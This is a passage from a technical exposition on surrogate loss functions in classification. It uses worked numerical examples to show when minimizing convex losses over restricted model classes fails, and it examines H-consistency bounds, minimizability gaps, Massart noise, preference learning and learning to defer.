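Now minimize the logistic loss. The distribution stays the same if we reverse the signs of all inputs and labels, so $b$ and $-b$ give the same risk. By convexity, $b = 0$ is at least as good as either. The margin is then $-w$ on the far points and $0.05w$ on the near ones, and the risk is

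$$R(w) = 0.1\,\phi(-w) + 0.9\,\phi(0.05\,w).$$

The logistic risk is 0.693 at $w = 0$ and 0.733 at $w = 1$, which gives the best linear rule. Its minimum is about 0.678, at a $w$ of about −1.2. A negative $w$ reverses every prediction of the best rule, so the model with the lowest logistic risk is wrong on 90% of the data. More data would only make the estimate of this $w$ more precise.

Each input has a fixed label, so an unrestricted model would make no errors. Adding $x^3$ as a second feature is enough for the same loss to lead to zero error, because the score $k\,x\,(0.25 - x^2)$ has the right sign at all four points for any positive $k$, and its logistic risk tends to zero as $k$ grows.

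The reversal isn't special to the logistic loss. Let $\nu$ be the share of far points and $M$ the distance of the near points from zero. Then $R(w) = \nu\,\phi(-w) + (1-\nu)\,\phi(Mw)$, and its slope at $w = 0$ is

$$R'(0) = \phi'(0)\,\big[(1-\nu)M - \nu\big].$$

For any convex calibrated loss, $\phi'(0)$ is negative. If the bracket is negative too, the risk increases as $w$ rises from zero, so by convexity its minimum is at a negative slope. The condition for reversal is therefore

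$$M < \frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

which is 1/9 when $\nu = 0.1$. The loss enters only through the sign of $\phi'(0)$, and the negative sign that makes it calibrated is also what produces the reversal here.

When 1% of the data is far away and $M$ is below 1/99, the surrogate's minimizer is wrong on 99% of the data. So even if some linear rule has a low error rate, the one that a convex loss selects may not. Finding the best linear rule is NP-hard in general, so even without the counterexample, it would have been surprising if minimizing an easily minimized convex loss always found that rule.

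### Restricting the decisions but not the scores

In the example, the decision has to change at a single cutoff and the score has to be a straight line. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) separate these two restrictions in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*. They have in mind decision rules that a law or a fairness requirement limits, regardless of the data.

Suppose a filter must make the same decision for two kinds of messages, though its scores for them may differ as long as they have the same sign. Kind A makes up 30% of messages and is always spam, while kind B makes up 70% and is spam a quarter of the time. Flagging everything gives an error rate of 52.5%, and flagging nothing gives 47.5%.

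If the filter flags everything, the logistic loss on kind A can approach zero, while the loss on kind B is lowest at a score just above zero, where it is 0.693. The average is then 0.485, compared with at least 0.602 if the filter flags nothing, so minimizing the logistic loss selects the worse rule. Minimizing the hinge loss selects the better one, because the lowest average hinge loss is 0.70 for flagging everything and 0.65 for flagging nothing.

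The ψ-transform explains the difference. When a rule fixes the sign of each score but not its size, each wrongly labelled input adds $\theta = |2\eta - 1|$ to the excess error and, for the logistic and hinge losses, $\psi(\theta)$ to the excess surrogate risk. The two totals always rank the permitted rules the same way if $\psi(\theta)$ is proportional to $\theta$, as it is for the hinge loss. For the logistic loss, $\psi(\theta)$ is roughly quadratic when $\theta$ is small, so errors on kind B get too little weight. Kitagawa and colleagues conclude that hinge losses are the only surrogates that remain consistent under such constraints. But the nonconvex sigmoid loss has the same ψ as the hinge loss, so by this calculation it would remain consistent too.

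Even the hinge loss can fail when the form of the score is restricted as well. On the four points, the best linear hinge score has a slope of −1. Kitagawa and colleagues give conditions under which a restricted form is still safe. The class of all nondecreasing scores between −1 and 1 meets them. In that range the hinge loss is $1 - m$, and a predictor's hinge risk is twice the average error rate of the rules we get by moving the cutoff evenly from −1 to 1. All these rules belong to the class, so the lowest hinge risk is twice the lowest error rate in it.

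On the four points, a step from −1 to +1 at zero has a hinge risk of 0.2 and an error rate of 10%, and nothing else in the class does better. The class allows no decisions that a linear rule with positive slope couldn't also make. It improves on linear rules because its scores can jump at zero, which gives the near points scores of ±1 without changing the scores of the far points. Kitagawa and colleagues show that training over this class reduces to a linear program, so training remains computationally practical.

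### What a gap around the boundary guarantees

Linear models can do better than this. Ben-David and colleagues also study the case where all inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the origin and some linear rule classifies all but a share $\nu$ of them correctly and at a distance of at least $M$ from its boundary. Let $B = 1/M$, and scale the rule so that a correct point at distance $M$ has a margin of 1.

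For the hinge loss, the guarantee takes three steps. The scaled rule has no hinge loss on the correct points and, with scores between −B and B, a loss of at most $B + 1$ on each of the others, so its hinge risk is at most $(B+1)\nu$. The rule that minimizes the hinge risk can't have a higher one. Its error rate is at most its hinge risk, because the hinge loss lies on or above the 0–1 loss. Hence

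$$\text{error of the hinge minimizer} \;\le\; (B+1)\,\nu.$$

This uses the same plain upper bound that was too weak for the spam filter, but here the existence of a good rule makes the surrogate risk itself small. If $\nu = 0.01$ and $B = 9$, the hinge minimizer is wrong on at most 10% of the data. On the four points, $B = 20$ and $\nu = 0.1$, so the bound is 210%, which guarantees nothing. The condition $(B+1)\nu > 1$ is equivalent to $M < \nu/(1-\nu)$, so the reversal becomes possible exactly when the bound exceeds 100%.

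No convex loss can do much better. Ben-David and colleagues show that for any of them, the worst-case error is at least

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\nu(B+1)}{2},\ \frac12\right).$$

For $\nu = 0.01$ and $B = 9$ this is 5%, so the hinge guarantee is within a factor of two of the best possible. In the worst case, the error rate is still between five and ten times that of the good rule. The upper bound doesn't depend on linearity, so it also holds for other classes whose scores stay in the same range.

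Other losses differ mainly in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. When the penalty is heavy, a few points far on the wrong side of the good rule can outweigh many small improvements elsewhere.

| Loss | Loss at margin −9 | How the limit on the guarantee grows with B |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 10 | in proportion to B |
| Logistic | 9.0 | roughly in proportion to B |
| Squared hinge | 100 | in proportion to B² |
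| Exponential | 8,103 | exponentially |

The constants in these limits are small, so the differences only become clear for large $B$. Suppose $B = 1{,}000$ and one input in 100,000 violates the margin. The hinge minimizer is then wrong on at most 1.0% of the data. For some distribution of this kind, the error is at least 7.8% with the squared hinge loss, and for some the error is at least 12.5% with the exponential loss. The result for the logistic loss only limits how good its guarantee could be. If the weights can be large, scaling up the good rule gives the logistic loss a guarantee that is worse than the hinge's by a logarithmic factor.

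Strong curvature helped the surrogate risk fall quickly with the sample size, but it is a disadvantage here. For strongly convex losses, the worst-case error also grows at least like $\nu B^2$ until it reaches a constant. Ben-David and colleagues combine this with the error from finite samples and find that the hinge loss still has the better worst-case guarantee in high dimensions. With $n$ examples, the hinge loss has an expected error of at most about $2(B+1)\nu$ plus a term proportional to $B^2/n$, and only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows.

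When $\nu = 0$, some linear rule separates the data perfectly and the hinge bound gives zero error. The logistic loss also succeeds, because scaling up the separating rule brings its risk arbitrarily close to zero. The squared loss, $(1-m)^2$, is calibrated but can fail on separable data, which makes it an exception to Ben-David and colleagues' statement that, for convex losses, success on separable data is equivalent to calibration. Suppose 20% of the data is at $x = 0$ with label −, 40% at 0.1 with label +, and 40% at 1 with label +. A cutoff at 0.05 makes no errors. The best linear score under the squared loss is about $0.23 + 0.84x$, which is positive at all three points, so it misclassifies the 20% at $x = 0$. Scaling up the separating rule doesn't help, because the squared loss also penalizes margins above 1.

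### Label noise that varies from input to input

In the four-point example, the best linear rule disagrees with the ideal classifier on 10% of the data. Requiring the ideal classifier to be linear is not enough when the labels are noisy.

Suppose half of the data is at $x = 1$, where the label is + with probability 0.9. Another 20% is at 0.05 and always has the label +, and the remaining 30% is at −0.05 and always has the label −. Predicting + to the right of zero gives the more probable label everywhere, with an error rate of 5%. Among linear scores, about $2.94x - 0.47$ has the lowest logistic risk. This score is negative at 0.05, so it also misclassifies that 20%, which raises the error rate to 25%. Separating the two points near zero would take a steep slope, which would give the point at 1 a very high score and a heavy loss on its 10% of negative labels. A linear score can therefore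 produce the best classifier, but no linear score is close to the ideal scores for the logistic loss at all three points.

Researchers call this kind of noise *Massart noise*. A rule in the class determines the correct label, and each label is then flipped with a probability that can vary across inputs but never exceeds some bound $q$ below one half. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, state a lower limit that applies to every decreasing convex loss, for linear rules with weight vectors of length at most 1. For each such loss there is a distribution in the unit disk, with every input at least $\gamma$ from the true boundary, on which the surrogate's minimizer has an error rate of

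$$\min\!\left(\frac{q}{8\gamma},\ \frac12\right).$$

With at most 10% noise and a gap of 0.025, that is no better than a coin flip.

If every label has the same flip probability $q$, a convex loss can work. Consider a loss equal to $(1-\lambda)$ times the size of the score for a wrong answer and $-\lambda$ times its size for a right one. At an input where the classifier is wrong with probability $e$, the expected loss is $(e - \lambda)$ times the size of the score. Setting $\lambda = q$ makes this zero wherever the classifier agrees with the true rule and positive wherever it doesn't, as if the labels had no noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a smoothed version succeeds when there is a gap around the boundary. Under Massart noise, no single $\lambda$ works for every input. Correctly classified inputs with less noise than $\lambda$ contribute a negative loss that grows in magnitude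 with the size of the score, which can offset the loss from wrong answers elsewhere.

Diakonikolas and colleagues still minimize this loss, but they keep the minimizer's predictions only in a region where its scores are large. They prove that some such region has an error rate of at most about $q$. Their algorithm then removes that region and trains again on the remaining inputs. The result is a list of linear rules rather than a single one, with an overall error of at most $q$ plus a small tolerance. Before this, no known efficient method could guarantee even 49% error with 1% Massart noise on arbitrary inputs. They also show that changing the convex loss wouldn't improve this scheme's guarantee by more than a constant factor.

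One can also change the labels, if several can be collected for each input. Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, study training on the majority vote of several independent labels. In the example with 5% error, enough votes would turn nearly all the labels at $x = 1$ into +. A linear rule would then separate the data almost perfectly, and minimizing the logistic loss would lead to the right rule. Cheng and Duchi argue more generally that majority voting can restore consistency for restricted classes when training on single labels fails.

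### A calibrated loss that loses to an uncalibrated one

With several classes, a calibrated loss can fail on linear models even when the labels have no noise. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, compare the Crammer–Singer loss with the *one-vs-all logistic loss*, which adds up a binary logistic loss for each class:

$$S(u,y) = \ln(1+e^{-u_y}) + \sum_{k\neq y}\ln(1+e^{u_k}).$$

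The best score for class $k$ is $\ln(p_k/(1-p_k))$, so the most probable class always gets the highest score and the loss is calibrated. The example with three priorities showed that the Crammer–Singer loss is not calibrated.

Long and Servedio generated data with 100 features and 10 classes, labeled by a linear model whose ten weight vectors all lay in a random two-dimensional subspace. They trained linear models on 10,000 examples and repeated the experiment five times. Average test accuracy was 87.5% with the one-vs-all logistic loss and 94.4% with Crammer–Singer. In one run, the accuracies were 82.6% and 94.2%.

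To show that this wasn't an accident of training, they constructed a distribution with eight classes and eight inputs evenly spaced around a circle. Each input belongs to its own class, and common classes, with 20% of the data each, alternate with rare ones, with 5% each. A linear model can label every input correctly if each class's weight vector points towards its input, because the correct class then always gets the highest score.

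Under the one-vs-all loss, each class has to separate its own input from all the others with a linear score. Raising a rare class's score at its own input raises it 71% as much at the two neighbouring inputs, which are only 45 degrees away and make up 40% of the data. This keeps the rare class's score low. At the minimum, its score at its own input is about 0.40, while the two neighbouring common classes have scores of about 1.47 there. The model therefore mislabels all four rare inputs, an error rate of 20%, and Long and Servedio prove that the exact minimizer also mislabels them.

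The Crammer–Singer loss depends only on differences between scores, so high scores for neighbouring classes do no harm as long as the true class leads. In the same example, multiplying the correct weight vectors by 3.5 gives every true class a lead of more than 1, which makes the loss zero. The general proof works the same way. If some set of scoring functions in the hypothesis class labels everything correctly, scaling it up makes the expected loss as small as we like. Since the loss is never less than the 0–1 loss, scoring functions that nearly minimize it make few errors.

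Long and Servedio call this property *realizable H-consistency*, which is H-consistency limited to distributions that some member of $H$ labels without error. The Crammer–Singer loss has it for every class of scoring functions that is closed under scaling, including deep networks of a fixed architecture with unrestricted outputs. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), a paper on learning to defer, describes the property as independent of Bayes consistency. A loss can have both properties. The multinomial logistic loss is Bayes consistent, and the same scaling argument applies to it because it too depends only on differences between scores and vanishes as the true class's lead grows.

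The positive result depends on the data being realizable. Zhong proves bounds for Crammer–Singer with a convex loss such as the hinge when the data are realizable, but shows that no useful bound relative to the hypothesis class exists in general.

### Whether to blame the loss or the scoring functions

Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, object to how Long and Servedio frame the comparison. On realizable data, one class has probability 1 at every input, and the Crammer–Singer loss is calibrated whenever one class has probability above one half. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) notes that the same condition is enough for the one-vs-all hinge loss. So all the losses are calibrated on the data where Long and Servedio compare them, and calibration can't explain why one succeeds and another fails.

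Zhang and Agarwal attribute the failure to the linear scores. In a linear model with several classes, the region where one class has the highest score is a polytope, bounded by pieces of several lines or planes. The one-vs-all loss trains each score to be positive inside its class's region and negative outside, but a linear score can only change sign along a single line or plane. They therefore replace the score of class $y$ by

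$$f_y(x) = g_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} g_k(x),$$

where each $g_k$ is linear. This is positive exactly where class $y$ leads. The model has as many parameters as before, and the class with the highest $f_y$ is also the class with the highest $g_y$, so the final classifier is still linear. With these scores, the one-vs-all logistic loss leads to zero error on any data that a linear model can label perfectly.

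In the example with two features and four classes, training on 10,000 points with ordinary linear scores gave an accuracy of 0.886, and the new scores raised it to 0.986. With 100 features and ten classes, the one-vs-all losses again fell short of perfect accuracy with linear scores but approached it with the new ones.

This repair works, but it also makes the two positions hard to tell apart. In terms of the linear functions $g_k$, the first part of the repaired loss is $\ln\big(1 + e^{\max_{k\neq y} g_k - g_y}\big)$, which belongs to the family of losses that Long and Servedio had already shown to succeed. We can describe the change as a new class of scores under the old loss or as a new loss on the old scores, but either way the guarantee applies to the loss and the class of scores together. In their *Author Response* to the reviewers, Zhang and Agarwal conclude that one shouldn't discard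 a loss just because it does badly with a simple class of scoring functions.

They also tested the repair on seven real datasets, where no linear model is known to be perfect. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | One-vs-all logistic, linear | One-vs-all logistic, repaired | One-vs-all hinge, linear | One-vs-all hinge, repaired | Multinomial logistic, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
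| Covertype | 69.4 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.9 | 66.1 |
| Digits | 87.0 | 89.8 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| USPS | 91.4 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| MNIST | 92.0 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.7 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| Sensorless | 65.4 | 79.2 | 53.8 | 77.9 | 82.7 |
| Letter | 71.3 | 76.6 | 60.6 | 78.0 | 76.4 |

The repair improved the hinge version on all seven datasets and the logistic version on five. On the other two, Covertype and CIFAR-10, it lowered the logistic version's accuracy by about three percentage points. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (2020) called the real-data results "mixed at best", since nothing suggests these datasets meet the theorem's assumption. Each figure comes from a single random starting point, which matters because the repaired training problem is no longer convex. Zhang and Agarwal don't recommend the repair as a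 practical strategy. It takes two to three times as long to train as Crammer–Singer or multinomial logistic regression, which generally do about as well.

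## Using H-consistency bounds and reading their gap terms

If success depends on the loss and the class of scores together, a guarantee should mention both. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, proposed an inequality that does. For every distribution and every predictor $f$ in the class $H$, an *H-consistency bound* states that

$$R_T(f) - R^*_{T,H} + M_T(H) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_S(f) - R^*_{S,H} + M_S(H)\big).$$

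The difference $R_T(f) - R^*_{T,H}$ is how far $f$'s target risk lies above the best in $H$, and the right-hand side has the same difference for the surrogate. The function $\Gamma$ is concave and non-decreasing, with $\Gamma(0) = 0$. It converts surrogate risk into target risk, as the inverse of $\psi$ did earlier. The terms $M_T(H)$ and $M_S(H)$ are the *minimizability gaps*, which mostly determine how useful the bound is.

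### What the gap measures

Write $C_S(f,x)$ for the conditional surrogate risk of $f$ at input $x$. The surrogate's gap is

$$M_S(H) = R^*_{S,H} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{f \in H} C_S(f, X)\Big].$$

The first term is the lowest risk that a single member of $H$ can reach. We can pick a different member of $H$ at each input in the second term, so that term can't be larger than the first, and the gap is never negative. The gap is the extra risk from having to use one predictor for all inputs.

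The gap is at most the *approximation error*, the best risk in $H$ minus the Bayes risk, and can be much smaller. Suppose each input determines its label, and predictors in $H$ can assign any score from −1 to 1 to each input independently. The best logistic risk in $H$ is then $\ln(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.313$ and the Bayes risk is zero, so the approximation error is 0.313. The gap is zero because a single predictor in $H$ can give every input its best available score.

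If we substitute the definition into the bound, $R^*_{S,H}$ cancels:

$$R_S(f) - R^*_{S,H} + M_S(H) = R_S(f) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{g \in H} C_S(g, X)\Big].$$

The bound compares $f$ with the average of the per-input minimums, not with the best member of $H$. The literature calls a class *complete* if it can produce any real score at each input, as linear models with an unrestricted intercept can. For a complete class, the per-input minimums are the same as for unrestricted predictors, so the gap equals the approximation error. For margin losses, the bound is then the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues, applied to members of $H$.

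The class substantially affects $\Gamma$ when its scores have a limited range. Awasthi and colleagues study linear models with bounded weights and an intercept between $-B$ and $B$. At the origin the score is just the intercept, so a small $B$ limits the model's confidence there. With $B = 0.1$, an excess hinge risk of 0.01 over the reachable minimum allows an excess error of 10 percentage points, compared with one point for an unrestricted range. For the logistic loss, the same restriction raises the figure from 14.1 to 22.5 points. Their results for neural networks with one hidden layer have the same form, with $B$ multiplied by a limit on the output weights.

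### When the gap vanishes

Both gaps are zero for ordinary classification when $H$ contains all measurable functions. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) gives a more general condition, which is that the approximation error is zero. The bound then implies Bayes consistency, because the target loss's excess risk goes to zero whenever the surrogate's does.

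Realizable data are the other standard case in which the gap vanishes, but this case also depends on the loss. Suppose some member of $H$ labels everything correctly, $H$ is closed under scaling, and the loss goes to zero as the true class's score lead grows. Scaling up the perfect predictor then drives the surrogate risk to zero, so the gap is zero. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves this for *comp-sum losses*, a family that includes cross-entropy.

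They also claim, too broadly, that in standard multiclass classification an H-consistency bound implies success on realizable data because the gaps vanish. In the eight-class example of Long and Servedio, a linear model can label every input correctly, so the target gap is zero. The one-vs-all logistic loss still has a gap of about 4.8 there, because it trains each class's score separately and no linear score can separate its class from the rest. That loss satisfies an H-consistency bound for linear models, with $\Gamma(t) = \sqrt{t}$, yet its minimizer is wrong on 20% of the data. The squared loss can fail in the same way with two classes. Its gap is about 0.49 on the three-point separable example where it misclassified 20% of the data.

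For robust error, the gap can be positive even with no restriction on $H$. Take two equally likely inputs less than $\delta$ apart, one always positive and the other always negative. A classifier can be robustly correct at either input alone, so both per-input minimums are zero. But none can be robustly correct at both, so the lowest robust error is 0.5, and the target gap is also 0.5.

### What the bound gains, and what it leaves open

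An H-consistency bound, unlike Bayes consistency, applies to an individual model from the class in use, even an imperfect one, so we can combine it with a limit on the error from finite data or incomplete optimization. If training brings the surrogate risk within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $H$ and both gap terms are zero, the target risk is within $\Gamma(\varepsilon)$ of the best in $H$.

When the surrogate gap is positive, the right-hand side stays positive even for the exact minimizer of the surrogate. In *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) isolate the remaining term, $\Gamma(M_S(H)) - M_T(H)$, a constant that depends on the class and the distribution and that training cannot reduce. So the hypothesis in $H$ that minimizes the surrogate loss need not minimize the target loss.

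Awasthi and colleagues call their guarantees significantly stronger than H-consistency. That is true of the bound as they first define it, without gap terms, but their theorems prove the version with gap terms. For linear models, no informative gap-free bound holds. In the four-point example of the previous section, the surrogate's minimizer misclassifies a share $1-\nu$ of the data, while the best linear rule misclassifies a share $\nu$. The difference approaches 1 as $\nu$ shrinks, so a gap-free bound would need $\Gamma(0)$ to be at least 1, which guarantees nothing because the error rate never exceeds 1.

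We can work out what the bound with gaps gives on those four points. With $\nu = 0.1$ and the near points at distance $M = 0.05$ from zero, the lowest logistic risk of a linear score is about 0.678. Every label is fixed, so the per-input minimums are zero and the surrogate gap is 0.678 as well. The best linear rule has an error rate of 0.1, which is the target gap. For the minimizer of the logistic risk, the bound becomes

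$$R_T(f) - 0.1 + 0.1 \;\le\; \psi^{-1}(0 + 0.678) \approx 0.996.$$

The actual error is 0.90. The bound is true but rules out almost nothing. Papers often replace $\psi^{-1}(t)$ with the simpler $\sqrt{2t}$, which here gives 1.16, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

In the second row of the table, the near points are at 0.5 instead of 0.05. In the third, they are still at 0.05, but the model has $x^3$ as an added feature.

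| Setting | Surrogate gap | Target gap | Error the bound allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near points at 0.05 | 0.678 | 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.90 |
| Near points at 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.1 | 0.893 | 0.10 |
| Near points at 0.05, with $x^3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, minimizing the logistic loss finds the best linear rule, but the bound would also allow an error of 89%. When the gap is large, the bound therefore can't show whether the surrogate has picked a good or bad model.

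Awasthi and colleagues describe the gap as something we "cannot hope to estimate or minimize". If we cautiously assume that the per-input minimums are zero, only the model's own logistic risk remains on the right side of the bound. The plain upper bound, error at most logistic risk divided by $\ln 2$, is then always at least as good. On the four points, the plain bound gives 0.978 and the H-consistency bound gives 0.996. To get a tighter H-consistency bound, we have to know something about how noisy the labels are.

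They also derive the linear bound we saw for labels that are never close to even. When labels are fixed and the logistic loss is in bits, it reduces to the plain upper bound. Their simulation uses nearly the same arrangement as the four points, with an eighth of the data at the two ends, the rest near zero, and a linear score that gets every near point slightly wrong. As the near points approach zero, the error rate and the logistic loss both approach seven eighths, so the bound is tight, though for a classifier that gets most of the data wrong.

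### Results for multiclass and adversarial losses

Zhong's thesis collects the bounds for multiclass losses by family. The comp-sum losses, which depend on the share that softmax (exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total) gives the true class, have the most regular results. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lists the conversion functions for $n$ classes:

- cross-entropy: $\sqrt{2t}$;
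- generalized cross-entropy, a family that is more tolerant of wrong labels: $\sqrt{2n^{\alpha}t}$, where $\alpha$ is the loss's parameter;
- mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the true class's softmax share: $nt$.

With $t = 0.001$, cross-entropy allows an excess error of 4.5 points for any number of classes, while mean absolute error allows one point with ten classes and 100 points with a thousand. Mean absolute error has a linear rate, but for two classes it is the sigmoid loss up to scale and, like that loss, barely corrects confident mistakes.

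*Max losses* penalize only the strongest competing class, as Crammer–Singer does. For these, Zhong obtains bounds with the $\rho$-margin loss but in general not with convex losses such as the hinge. *Sum losses* add a penalty for every competing class, and whether they have a bound also depends on the margin loss. The Weston–Watkins hinge, for example, has no bound on complete hypothesis classes because of the ties described earlier.

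In 2026, *Linear-Core Surrogates* claimed a linear bound, $\Gamma(t) = t$, for sum losses built from its smooth losses, with any number of classes. The proof assumes that every pair of classes can have its ideal lead at the same time. With logistic tails, the ideal lead is 1 plus the log-odds between the two classes. But leads add up, so if class 1 has its ideal lead over class 2, and class 2 has its ideal lead over class 3, then class 1 leads class 3 by 1 more than the ideal.

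A calculation at a single input shows that the claim is false. If the class probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, ranking the second class first raises the error rate by 0.05 but can raise the surrogate risk by as little as 0.018. If the probabilities are 0.43, 0.42 and 0.15, the same mistake raises the error rate by 0.01 and can raise the surrogate risk by as little as about 0.0007. The increase in error is five times smaller, but the increase in surrogate risk is about 25 times smaller, so the excess error scales with the square root of the excess surrogate risk. The linear guarantee for two classes still holds.

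For adversarial error, Awasthi and colleagues prove that no useful bound exists for the worst-case versions of convex losses or the sigmoid loss, under mild conditions on $H$. This is again because the zero function minimizes these surrogates at an input where both labels are equally likely. Its robust error there is 1, although 1/2 is achievable, so any valid $\Gamma$ must be at least 1/2 even at zero. Both gaps are zero, so the failure comes entirely from the loss.

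The worst-case $\rho$-margin loss does have a bound. If its gap is at most $\varepsilon$, then for the same bounded linear models

$$R_T(f) - R^*_{T,H} \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{\min(B,\rho)}\big(R_S(f) - R^*_{S,H} + \varepsilon\big).$$

This is compatible with the earlier result that, for certain linear models, no continuous margin loss is consistent on all distributions, since $\varepsilon$ can be large on the distributions where consistency fails. Limits on label noise also help. If the more probable label always has probability at least 0.7 and $B$ is at least 1, the worst-case hinge loss has a linear bound with a factor of 1.75.

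Zhong also trained networks on smooth adversarial versions of the comp-sum losses. These networks had higher ordinary and robust accuracy than those trained with TRADES, a leading method for robust training, in every setting tested. The losses came from the theory, but the accuracy results don't show how large their gaps were.

### Letting the conversion depend on the predictor

The bounds so far use one conversion function for every predictor and input. In *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, Mao and colleagues allow extra factors that vary with both, which can tighten the bound. For example, let $t$ be the quantity inside $\Gamma$, and let $q$ be the share of inputs at which $f$ gives the less probable label. For the logistic loss on a complete class, the usual bound is $\sqrt{2t}$. Only the inputs counted in $q$ add to the excess error, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality improves the bound to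 $\sqrt{2qt}$. With $t = 0.01$ and $q = 0.05$, the bound falls from 14.1 percentage points to 3.2.

We don't usually know $q$. But if few points have label probabilities close to even, a small excess error implies a small $q$, and substituting this into the bound gives the faster rates under the Mammen–Tsybakov noise condition. Mao and colleagues extend these rates to multiclass classification. On the four points, $q$ is 0.9 and the refined bound is 1.10, so a better conversion doesn't make a bound with a large gap useful.

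H-consistency bounds also relate classification to *bipartite ranking*, which aims to score positive examples above negative ones. One bound limits the excess loss of RankBoost, a boosting method for ranking, to at most AdaBoost's excess loss multiplied by the predictor's classification error. A classifier with few errors therefore ranks well under RankBoost's loss. Logistic regression has a similar guarantee with a different factor, but the hinge loss has none.

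### Preference learning with near-identical answers

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) applies these bounds to language models trained on pairs of answers, and argues that the usual logistic loss gives no guarantee even when the gaps vanish. Suppose two answers to a prompt are near-synonyms, so no model in the class can make their scores differ by more than 0.01, and people always prefer the second. A model that scores them equally has a logistic loss of 0.693, and the best possible is 0.688, so its excess loss is 0.005. But if the tie goes to the first answer, the model ranks the pair wrongly every time. Lowering the limit on the score difference shrinks the excess loss but leaves the ranking error at 1, so any valid $\Gamma$ must be at least 1 everywhere.

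This is the limited-range effect again, with $B$ close to zero. The result is sound for such classes, but the paper's summary overstates it with the claim that minimizing the surrogate loss "to zero" can leave a high ranking error. In the example the loss stays near 0.69, and a loss near zero would force the ranking error close to zero.

It is also unclear which language models meet the assumption. The paper says that they meet it naturally, but later says that their scores are unbounded and that training can scale them up. These claims can't both be true, because a class that can rank a pair correctly and multiply its scores by any constant can make the difference between the pair's scores arbitrarily large. The paper itself proves that the logistic loss works under those conditions on a finite set of consistent preferences.

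The proposed repair subtracts a margin $\gamma$ from the score difference $u$ before applying the loss $\phi$. The resulting bound has two gap terms and an additional approximation term. They all cancel, leaving

$$R_T(f) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi(u - \gamma)]}{\phi(-\gamma)},$$

where $u$ is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly. This is the plain upper bound for the shifted loss. It may be small or large, depending on whether the model can reach the margin. A fixed margin would push near-synonyms apart for no good reason, so Mohri and Zhong make it proportional to the difference in meaning between the answers.

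They compare the method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and with SimPO, a variant with a fixed margin. On the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, the score difference exceeded a target margin on 58.0% of test pairs for DPO, 63.0% for SimPO and 72.3% for the new method. They report a 58.5% win rate in head-to-head comparisons of the generated answers. The win rate is more relevant, because the method is trained to increase the margins that the other figure measures. Neither comparison tests whether DPO failed for the reason given in the theorem.

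### Learning to defer

So far, surrogates with a bound have failed on realizable data only when they trained each score separately or penalized large margins. In *learning to defer*, where the classifier can pass an input to an expert, cross-entropy can also fail on realizable data despite having a bound.

Suppose the spam filter can forward messages to a human moderator. A wrong label costs 1, and forwarding costs 1 if the moderator is wrong and 0 otherwise. The filter has a score for each label and one for forwarding. Let $s_y$ and $s_d$ be the softmax shares of the true label and of forwarding. A surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag proposed in 2020 is $-\ln s_y$, plus $-\ln s_d$ when the moderator is right. It is Bayes consistent and has H-consistency bounds. Now give the filter one feature, $x$, and linear scores:

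| x | Share of messages | Correct label | Moderator | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | spam half the time | always right | forward |
| 0.01 | 20% | never spam | always wrong | label "not spam" |
| 1 | 70% | never spam | always right | either |

A linear filter can do all of this without error. But at $x = 1$, where either decision would be fine, the surrogate is lowest when $s_y$ and $s_d$ are both one half, so it penalizes a clear decision. A linear model can keep those two scores close at $x = 1$ only if their difference changes slowly, so it can't switch from forwarding to labelling between 0 and 0.01. As the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the filter labels both small groups "not spam" and is wrong on 5% of all messages. The target gap is zero, and the surrogate gap is about 0.11.

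*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* notes that in deferral generally, the gap may not vanish on realizable data, so an H-consistency bound doesn't imply realizable H-consistency. Conversely, according to Mao and colleagues' paper on deferral, minimizing a loss that Madras and co-authors proposed in 2018 finds a perfect system whenever $H$ contains one, but the loss isn't Bayes consistent and so has no H-consistency bound. Anyone choosing between these two losses had to decide whether to rely on the model class or on the data being clean.

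In 2023, Mozannar and co-authors proposed a loss that succeeds on realizable data, and left open whether it was Bayes consistent. Mao and colleagues proved that it is, as part of a family that has both properties. With $c$ for the cost of forwarding a message, their losses have the form

$$c\,\Psi(s_y) + (1-c)\,\Psi(s_y + s_d),$$

where $\Psi$ never increases and goes to zero as its argument approaches 1. When the moderator is right, $c$ is 0, and the loss depends only on the two shares' sum. The filter can commit fully to either option without a penalty. When the moderator is wrong, $c$ is 1, and only the correct label will do.

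On realizable data, scaling up a perfect filter's scores therefore drives the loss to zero. Every mistake has a loss of at least $\Psi(2/3)$. If neither the true label nor forwarding has the highest score, their combined share is at most two thirds, and if the filter forwards to a moderator who is wrong, the true label's share is at most one half. With $\Psi(s) = -\ln s$, each mistake has a loss of at least 0.405, so a filter whose average loss is near zero makes almost no mistakes.

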